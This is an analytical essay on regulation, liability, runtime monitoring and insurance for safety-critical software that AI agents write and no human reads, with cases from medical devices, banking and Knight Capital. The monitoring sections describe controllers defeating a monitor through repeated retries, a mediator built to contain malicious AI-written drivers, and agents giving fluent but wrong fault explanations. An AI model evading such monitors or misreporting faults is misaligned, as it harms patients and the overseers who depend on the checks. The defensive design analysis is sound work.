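### What the FDA asks for

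The FDA has separate documents for software in a device, software used to make devices, and generative AI in a device. People who argue about AI-written code often confuse them.

The FDA comes closest to asking for code review of device software in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). The document recommends that firms evaluate source code against their coding guidelines and the detailed design, and notes that they often do this through inspections and walkthroughs. It also recommends tracing every function in the code back to the design and the risk analysis. It says that testing alone is usually not enough, and that finding no errors "may mean the testing was superficial."

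In all of this guidance, "should" means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it, so a manufacturer could use a proof instead of an inspection and explain why. A lack of independence would be harder to justify. The FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and suggests using an outside firm or staff who took no part in the design. It also recommends that testing be independent of coding, with testers using different tools from the programmers. A company that had one model write both the code and the tests would go against both recommendations. Frequent rewrites would also be expensive, because the manufacturer should work out how even a small change affects the whole system.

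The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out what the agency wants to see before a device goes on sale. Every manufacturer should supply:

- a description of the software and a diagram of its architecture
- its requirements and the risk management file
- a system test plan with results
- a history of tested versions
- a list of known faults that the manufacturer has decided not to fix

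If a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, the manufacturer should also send the FDA the detailed design and unit tests. The FDA judges this risk before considering any safeguards, so an interlock that lowers the software's class under IEC 62304 would not reduce the documentation needed in the United States. The FDA does not list source code among the documents for either level of risk, although it can ask for more information.

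Some of these documents are awkward for a team that hasn't read its code. For each unfixed fault, the manufacturer should assess the effect on safety and, where possible, give the cause, so a person or an agent has to investigate the code. The design should also come before the code. The FDA warns that records made long afterwards could raise doubts about whether the developer controlled the design. An agent can now write a complete set of design documents in an afternoon, and an FDA reviewer might not be able to tell that they were written after the program was finished.

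The second document covers software that a manufacturer uses in production or in its quality system, such as a program that tests each finished device on the assembly line. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that the document replaces section 6 of the 2002 principles and lets companies match their checks to the risk. Where the risk is low, a tester can explore the program without following a script. The FDA lists AI tools as an example of software that companies can assess this way. Unread code is easiest for a device company to use in this kind of software, but the company can't apply the lighter checks to software in the device itself. Assessing a coding agent as a tool also wouldn't verify the programs it writes.

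The third document, from August 2026, is about devices that contain a generative model. In it, the FDA describes a possible way to evaluate these devices, loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. Supporters of using code that no human has reviewed would like the answer to be yes, but the FDA's paper doesn't apply to an ordinary program just because an AI agent wrote it.

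### Innolitics' case and the objections

Innolitics, the consultancy whose hypothetical heart-failure detector consists mostly of AI-written code, bases its optimism partly on precedent. Most devices reach the American market when their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has cleared a lung-analysis program that runs only from typed commands, as well as software libraries that other companies build into their apps. One company rewrote a heart-monitoring program in Python and got clearance by comparing it with a device written in LabVIEW, an older language.

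These cases show that the agency is flexible about how companies build and package software, but not that it would accept code nobody has read. Innolitics names 12 cleared devices as precedents and describes none of them as AI-written. It also counts 963 software devices cleared since 2016 that use AI or machine learning, but this means the devices contain a model, not that AI wrote their code.

There seems to be no public record of a cleared medical device with mostly AI-written software, but applicants don't have to disclose in the public summary whether AI wrote the code.

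Innolitics is more cautious in practice than its headline suggests. The consultancy reviews each change before accepting it, and its specification limits function length and code complexity to keep changes small enough to check. It also insists that the evidence be true of the code, "which is where the work lives." It therefore makes a good case for AI-written code in medical devices, but only a partial case for unread code. Innolitics sells this service with a guarantee of clearance, so it has a reason to play down the difficulties.

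The consultancy Innolitics documents the requirements after the cardiologists' prototype works, but the FDA wants design records to keep pace with development. Innolitics argues that the prototype only expresses what the doctors want and that the regulated design starts afterwards. This argument is less convincing because the prototype's core logic ends up in the finished product.

The wrapper checks only that a result is within expected bounds, so if the program wrongly reports that a patient has no sign of heart failure, the wrapper will pass the result on.

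In *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient*, Pradeep (2026) objects that tests based on requirements can't reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated. In one example, an AI-written function silently drops any record that contains an unusual combination of characters. The combination appears in one real record in 10,000 and in none of the test records. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen real records would miss the fault about nine times in ten.

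Human programmers make such mistakes too, and better tests would help. Property-based testing could try thousands of odd characters in the input records and check that every record either comes out or produces an error message. Pradeep recommends testing beyond the specification and monitoring the software after release, which the author's company sells. The article is less reliable on regulation. It cites FDA draft guidance from January 2025 as a sign that the agency is tightening its treatment of AI-generated code, but that guidance covers AI components inside devices.

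### Tools that hospitals make for themselves

A doctor can now ask an AI agent for a dose calculator and use it the same day. In the United States, the FDA's policy on software functions is that licensed practitioners are not manufacturers if they make software solely for their own practice and don't promote it to others. Congress has also removed some kinds of software, such as administrative tools, from the definition of a medical device.

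European law lets hospitals make their own devices without the usual certification, but sets more conditions. The hospital has to show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, run a quality system, and publish a declaration about the device. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another organisation.

Patients are probably more likely to encounter unread code in tools like these than in a device from an established manufacturer. The United States has no register of such tools, so nobody knows how many are in use. A faulty calculator would be as dangerous to each patient as a commercial product with the same fault, although it would reach fewer people.

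### Financial rules that mention code review

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Under Article 16 of its detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a firm must have a procedure for testing and approving its computer systems before use, including "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing". The firm must then analyse the weaknesses it finds, and make and carry out a plan to deal with them. Where feasible, it must do the same for source code from suppliers and open-source projects.

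This is a clearer legal duty to review code than any in aviation or medicine. But the regulation describes the review by the testing it covers, static and dynamic, and doesn't mention a person reading the code. A static analyser can do the static testing, and dynamic testing means running the program. An automated review would therefore probably satisfy the wording, though no supervisor seems to have published a decision confirming this.

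Article 17 may be the bigger obstacle to using agents. It requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request it or carry it out. A bank that let one group of agents write, check and approve a payment system would have trouble showing that independence. It could instead have a separate team approve the release based on test results, without reading the code.

Article 16 also covers systems that staff build outside the IT department, with checks proportionate to the risk. The rules therefore cover a trader who has an agent write a pricing tool, but they may not cover an American doctor who has one write a dose calculator.

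Companies that handle card payments have to follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks enforce through contracts. Requirement 6.2.3 requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The standard's notes allow manual review, automated review or a combination. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to companies that choose manual review. It requires a reviewer who is not the author and who knows secure coding, and management has to approve the change.

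A company that reviews code by machine avoids the rule about who may review it. This exemption probably made sense when the machine was a scanner checking human-written code for a fixed list of known flaws. It makes less sense if the reviewer is a language model that misses the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. The requirement also covers only security, so code that charges every customer twice could pass the review.

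The rules for automated trading focus more on making a person responsible. EU rules require a firm's senior management to designate somebody to authorise each new trading algorithm or substantial update. In the United States, the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm at a brokerage must register with FINRA, the industry's regulator, which involves an exam. An AI agent can't register, so the firm has to name a person as the designer. Neither the EU nor the US rule requires the responsible person to read the code.

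### What supervisors and banks have said

Financial supervisors have said much about AI but little about the code it writes. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about financial firms' reliance on a small number of AI providers. In November, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would have firms keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters. In December, BaFin, the German regulator, published guidance on applying DORA to AI systems, and FINRA listed agents that act without human validation or approval as a risk in its annual oversight report for 2026.

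No major supervisor seems to have made a separate binding rule for AI-written code, so the general rules on testing and approving changes apply. This suits a bank with good evidence, but each bank must guess how much evidence its supervisor will want. A cautious bank will keep its human reviewers until another bank's experience shows how much is enough.

Large banks have openly discussed their use of AI coding agents but have been less clear about who reads the code. When Goldman Sachs announced a trial of the coding agent Devin in July 2025, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, expected to start with hundreds of copies and said engineers would supervise their work. In October 2025, Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that AI had carried out about a million code reviews since January, freeing around 100,000 hours of work a week. She did not say whether people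 still read the same changes.

Morgan Stanley built an AI tool that turns old code into plain-English specifications, which developers use to rewrite the programs. By June 2025 the tool had processed nine million lines of code. Few people at the bank still understand the old code, so a mistake in a specification could carry over into the new program unless someone compares the two programs' results.

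These statements are more than a year old, and practice has probably changed as agents have improved. None of the three banks has said publicly that it releases payment or trading code that nobody has read.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software written entirely by people nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failure in a 2013 order.

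Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a setting that switches a feature on) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

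A technician installed the update on only seven of eight servers. When trading opened, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. Outside investors rescued the company within days, and a competitor acquired it the next year.

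Knight's staff initially made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which left Power Peg active on all eight. They had also overlooked 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned a Power Peg error.

Code review might have prevented the loss, but only if the reviewer had asked what else used that flag. Someone who read just the changed lines would have seen code that worked. Comparing the eight servers would have caught the problem more reliably, as would a limit that stopped trading once the firm's position grew too large. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind and for not requiring a second technician to check the installation. A bank running code that no one had read would need these controls even more, because its staff would take longer to work out what had gone wrong.

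### Speed, reversal and who pays

Whether people can undo the harm software causes depends more on what the software does than on its sector. The usual argument for being more relaxed about financial software is that money can be returned, but Knight could not get most of its money back because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

| Failure | How fast the harm comes | Whether people can undo it | Who bears it |
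|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner's flight controls fail | Seconds | No | Passengers and crew |
| A drug pump gives an overdose | Minutes to hours | Sometimes, if staff notice in time | The patient |
| Diagnostic software misses a disease | Months or years | Sometimes, if a later test finds it | Possibly many patients |
| A bank sends a payment twice | At once | Usually | The customer at first, then the bank |
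| A trading program runs out of control | Minutes | Rarely | Mostly the firm and its shareholders |
| Accounting software shows false shortfalls | Years | The money, but not the punishment | The people accused |

The speed of a failure limits what people can do after release. Nobody at Knight could have read the code in 45 minutes. Diagnostic software leaves far more time, but nothing alerts anyone when it misses a disease, so a fault may affect thousands of patients before anybody looks for it.

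Who is harmed by a software failure also matters. Knight's owners lost their own money, and the risk of such a loss gives a trading firm a strong reason to test its software and limit its positions. A patient has no say in whether a manufacturer reads its code, and usually cannot find out. A double payment by a bank falls between these cases because the bank refunds the money, but the customer may miss a rent payment while waiting.

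The last row of the table describes Britain's Post Office. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. Some went to prison. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Horizon only kept accounts, so ranking software by physical danger to decide what people needed to read would have put it near the bottom.

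## After release: containing faults, repairing unread code and answering for it

Some faults will get past every check, whether or not anyone reads the code. The fifth premise is that developers can contain these faults and that someone can answer for the damage. Someone also has to diagnose and repair the faults, which may be harder if nobody has read the program.

### A large controller behind a small monitor

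A runtime monitor is a small separate program that watches a system in operation and steps in when the system is about to break a safety limit. The Simplex design adds a simple backup that can take over. In the drug pump, it could work like this:

1. The normal controller, a large program that nobody has read, calculates how fast the motor should turn.
2. Before the command reaches the motor, the monitor calculates the total dose the patient would have received if the motor carried it out. The monitor keeps its own count of the motor's turns and doesn't rely on the controller's records.
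3. If the total is within the pharmacist's maximum, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, a switch disconnects the controller, and the backup stops the motor and calls a nurse.

If the monitor, switch and backup work, no error in the controller can push the dose above the maximum. If these three parts come to 1,000 lines, one person could read them carefully in five hours, compared with 250 hours for a 50,000-line controller, and a proof would take fairly little work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller, which suits a team whose agent often rewrites the program.

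In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha, the computer scientist who developed Simplex, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or alter items. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program.

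A pump's monitor can't check its controller that completely, because nobody can tell from a single command whether it is the right treatment. The monitor can only check whether the backup could still keep the patient safe afterwards. Sha would accept any command that passes this test, even though it might be the wrong treatment.

Aircraft already use this idea. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

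They also describe a closer parallel to unread code, the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that lets outsiders submit programs to control its robots. Its operators don't verify the programs, because a filter alters any command that would make the robots collide. The filter makes it reasonable to run a stranger's code, but a failure there would damage only a small robot.

### When the backup can't help

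The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

A car travelling towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres a second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 75 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car needs another 15 metres, so a monitor might switch to the brakes 90 metres from the wall. But if the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the car will hit the wall at about 21 metres a second. The car would crash even if the monitor's code had been proved correct, because the engineers used the wrong figure for the brakes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction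 from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also finds that safe switching depends on how well engineers know the conditions from which the backup can recover.

A painkiller can continue to take effect after the pump stops, so a monitor that stops the pump only once the patient's breathing slows may act too late.

Some systems have no safe state. A car can stop, and an aircraft can sometimes circle, but stopping a pump that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure could kill the patient. The backup would have to keep a suitable dose flowing, and the monitor would have to switch to it early enough that this dose would not take the total over the maximum. Diagnostic software is even harder to back up, because neither "disease" nor "no disease" is a safe default. A backup could at most refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

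The monitor may also enforce the wrong limit, such as an adult's maximum for an infant, or intervene because of a bad reading. Unnecessary interventions can be dangerous, as when MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

When a monitor controls a pain-relief pump, a loose sensor on a patient's finger may give it the same low oxygen reading as a patient who has stopped breathing. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can't be both reliable and useful if two situations look identical to it but need different decisions. If the monitor stops the pump whenever it gets this reading, patients with loose sensors will go without pain relief, but if it leaves the pump running, it won't protect the patient who has stopped breathing. The pump needs another sensor,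 because better code would still receive the same reading in both cases.

Wan and colleagues also show how repeated attempts can defeat a monitor. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and its errors are independent. If the controller responds to each refusal with a different dangerous command, the monitor has a 40% chance of accepting one within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious. A fixed arithmetic check on an accurate dose count avoids this problem because it never accepts a command above the limit.

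The monitor also needs protection from the program it checks. If the unread controller converts the sensor readings before the monitor gets them, the monitor depends on unread code. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that the monitor, switch and backup need stronger assurance than the complex function, and that any processing they share with that function needs the same assurance as the monitor. For the pump, the clearest way to protect the monitor would be to run it on a separate processor with its own sensor.

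A monitor also adds cost and parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job. A pump maker should therefore ask what patients gain from the large controller before working out how to contain it.

### Comparing each command with the request

A dose limit can't catch every dangerous command. If a nurse sets a rate of 5 millilitres an hour and the maximum is 10, a faulty controller can run the pump at 8 without triggering the monitor.

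Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose a stricter design for AI-written device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks. The driver can only propose an action. A fixed program called a mediator keeps the original request and carries out the action only if it matches. If the request is to write to block 100 of a disk and the driver proposes block 200, the mediator refuses. Block 200 is a valid address, so an ordinary safety check could allow the write, which could overwrite someone's data. A pump's mediator would refuse to deliver 8 millilitres an hour when the nurse had asked for 5.

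The design is meant to contain even a malicious driver. But the mediator has to receive the original request, control every route to the hardware, and have a complete list of the results the hardware can report. It also can't make the driver act, so a pump with this protection could still deliver nothing. Hu and colleagues have not yet built or tested the design.

### Language models and monitors

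Recent research has used language models both to write monitors and to act as monitors. Neither use removes the need for independent checks.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements into a formal notation for the order of events. The best, GPT-5.2, was right on 83% of first attempts. The models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, which they translated correctly in only 17% of attempts. A typical wrong answer permitted the override when neither condition applied but didn't forbid it when one did. A model could make the same mistake with the rule that a nurse may override the pump's limit unless the patient is an infant. These models are about a year old and newer ones would probably do better, but people can easily miss this error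 too.

In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model writes a safety policy as code, and a tool proves that the code meets its stated conditions, though those conditions could still be wrong. The policy then checks an AI agent's actions before they happen. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also calls for independent checks on AI-written monitors, and warns that a threshold chosen through testing is not a formal guarantee.

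In Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith's *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), language models identify events, such as the arrival of an invoice, and formal logic checks whether the sequence of events follows the rules. Small models used this way did at least as well as leading models that judged the whole sequence themselves. Models working alone became less accurate with more rules and with greater distance between related events. A pump already records events such as button presses as data, so its monitor could use the formal logic without a language model.

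*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using language models to help predict trouble while leaving enforcement to formal methods. A language model may respond too slowly for a car or a medical robot. Ferrando also argues that certification rules need to change so that regulators accept evidence gathered while a system is running.

### Releasing gradually and going back

Developers can also limit the damage by giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose the pump's new software harms one patient in every 10,000 treatments. If 10,000 pumps each give ten treatments a day, a release to all of them would harm about ten people on the first day. A release to 100 pumps would have about a 95% chance of harming at least one patient within 30 days, and the maker could then stop the release. Far fewer people would be harmed, but the maker would still find the fault by hurting somebody.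 A gradual release helps only if staff notice the harm and connect it with the software.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works well for websites but less well for software that has already done something irreversible. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for updates of this kind.

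A pump maker that rolls back an update has to make sure that the old version can read data saved by the new one and that no pump changes version during a treatment. The old version also has to be safe. When Knight Capital's staff removed new trading code during the company's 2012 failure, they triggered a fault in the older code on more servers.

### Who can find the fault

Stanford Law School thinks AI-written code may well be better than human code, but worries that when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people will have stopped reading code years earlier. Pradeep imagines a diagnostic program that misclassifies patients' results 18 months after release. The team can't fully explain the failure because nobody on it fully wrote the code.

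In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers understand why a program is the way it is, and that documents can't fully replace this understanding. Once the people who understand a program leave, later changes tend to damage it. A team that never reads its code may never develop that understanding.

Relying on AI may weaken skills. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. A 2025 study of Polish clinics found that after they began using AI for some colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of those done without it, down from 28% before. The first study measured learning over a short period,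 and the second couldn't rule out other causes, so neither shows how a software team's skills would change over ten years.

The reply is that agents can now explain and repair code they have never seen. At the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted security flaws and fixed 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. Today's agents are much stronger. People also struggle with code written by people. For example, engineers needed weeks to find the fault that silenced an Ohio control room's alarms before the 2003 blackout.

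This reply is convincing for faults that a team can reproduce. If a file always crashes a program, an agent can try repairs until the crash stops, and anyone can confirm the result. A pump that gave one overdose in two years is much harder to investigate. An agent may offer a fluent but wrong explanation, and nobody on the team will know the program well enough to doubt it. An agent can also explain what code does without knowing what its designers intended, so if the pump refuses a dose just after midnight, the agent may not be able to tell whether that is a fault or a safety measure.

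The pump's makers could have each pump record every input and command with its exact time. After an overdose, they could replay the record and ask an agent to explain the cause. If the explanation is right, the agent should be able to predict which other inputs will cause an overdose, and engineers can test those predictions without reading the whole program. The company could also rehearse by planting a fault before release and timing how long its staff and agents take to find it.

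Some developers would have the agent write the program again. Hu and colleagues describe this practice, in which people maintain the specification and treat the code as disposable. But if the original fault came from a gap in the specification, the new program may have the same fault. The maker would also lose the evidence from years of use.

The law may leave little time to investigate. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September, manufacturers have had 24 hours to give an early warning of a security flaw that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to submit a full notification. They must file a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Medical devices are exempt and have their own EU rules, which generally give a manufacturer at most 15 days to report a serious incident,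 or 10 if a patient has died. The manufacturer must then investigate the incident.

### Liability in Europe

Stanford Law School also argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. If nobody wrote, reviewed or tested the code by hand, it is unclear whether to blame the engineers who designed the process, the AI company or the seller.

The EU has largely answered this question for injuries to patients. It has held producers liable for defective products since 1985 and updated its rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date and expressly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or on its own.

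An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A patient who received an overdose from a pump therefore wouldn't have to show that anyone should have read its code. This supports the argument, made in reply to Stanford, that the maker is liable however it made the product.

Several of the directive's details matter for unread code:

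- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one without excessive difficulty, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely.
- The maker remains responsible for faults introduced by its updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
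- A contract can't remove the maker's liability to the injured person.

Makers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. A maker's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, so a maker that chose not to read the code would have trouble using this defence if a competent reader could have found the defect.

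The pump maker might try to recover its costs from the company behind the coding agent. That company's contract will usually limit such claims, and the directive's introduction says that mere source code is information, not a product. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are now divided over reviving such rules.

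The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a company's trading losses, so a bank that lost money because of unread code would have to rely mainly on its contracts.

### Liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so the rules vary by state. Courts usually treat software inside a device as part of the device, but they have disagreed about whether software sold on its own is a product. In many states, someone who blames a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An injured person can also sue for negligence. The maker's decision not to read its code could matter a great deal in such a case, because the maker would have to persuade a jury that its tests and proofs were a reasonable substitute.

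If a pump maker is sued over code it never read, the first person to read that code may be an expert witness for the other side. In a 2013 case against Toyota, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a crash that killed one woman and injured another. An expert witness had examined the source code that controlled the car's throttle and testified that faults in it could cause unintended acceleration. Toyota denied that its software was to blame.

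Makers of devices that have passed the FDA's full premarket approval are immune from most claims under state law. This immunity generally doesn't extend to devices that the agency cleared because they were equivalent to earlier products, which include most infusion pumps.

Contracts matter more when one business harms another. Stanford Law School points out that software companies still sell their products "AS IS" and limit what customers can recover, using standard terms written for human-made code. CrowdStrike says its contract limits what it owes Delta Air Lines for the 2024 failure, which Delta says cost it $500 million. But in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim based partly on the allegation that CrowdStrike had not properly tested the update. A contractual limit may not apply to such a claim, so a seller of unread code can't assume its standard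 terms will protect it.

### What signing off means

Someone who signs off a release accepts responsibility for the decision to use the software. A senior engineer could not read all the code in an airliner, but can reasonably confirm that the evidence is complete and that competent people checked it, and can know which risks remain.

Seemann expects courts to punish whoever signed off, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual engineers went to prison. Those engineers had helped to deceive regulators, so the case is a weak precedent for honest mistakes. American medical device law offers a better one. Since a 1975 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors have been able to convict a company officer of a misdemeanour over an illegal product if the officer had the authority to prevent the violation, even if the officer did not know about it. Under that rule, not having read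 the code would not be a defence.

Holding people responsible for systems they don't understand may still not make anyone safer. Seemann notes that in June 2026 Denmark approved Tesla's self-driving system on the condition that the driver remained responsible. He expects people to "play the odds". Similarly, a manager who signs hundreds of releases without trouble may stop examining the evidence. The signature is worth more if the manager has time to investigate and can delay the release without being punished.

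### What insurers will cover

Stanford Law School says that insurers have no category for software that no person reviewed and that AI tested against simulated services. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI more broadly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI, including one for product liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

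These exclusions were probably written with chatbots and similar products in mind. No court seems to have decided whether an overdose "arises from" generative AI when an AI wrote the pump's ordinary software. A pump maker should get its insurer's answer in writing before it needs to make a claim.

A few specialist insurers offer AI cover, usually after testing or auditing the system. They mostly insure against an AI model performing badly, rather than against faults in a program that a model wrote. No major insurer seems to have published terms for unread code in safety-critical products. This could keep a medical device off the market in Europe, where manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability. A large company might use its own reserves, but a small one may need an insurer willing to accept its evidence.
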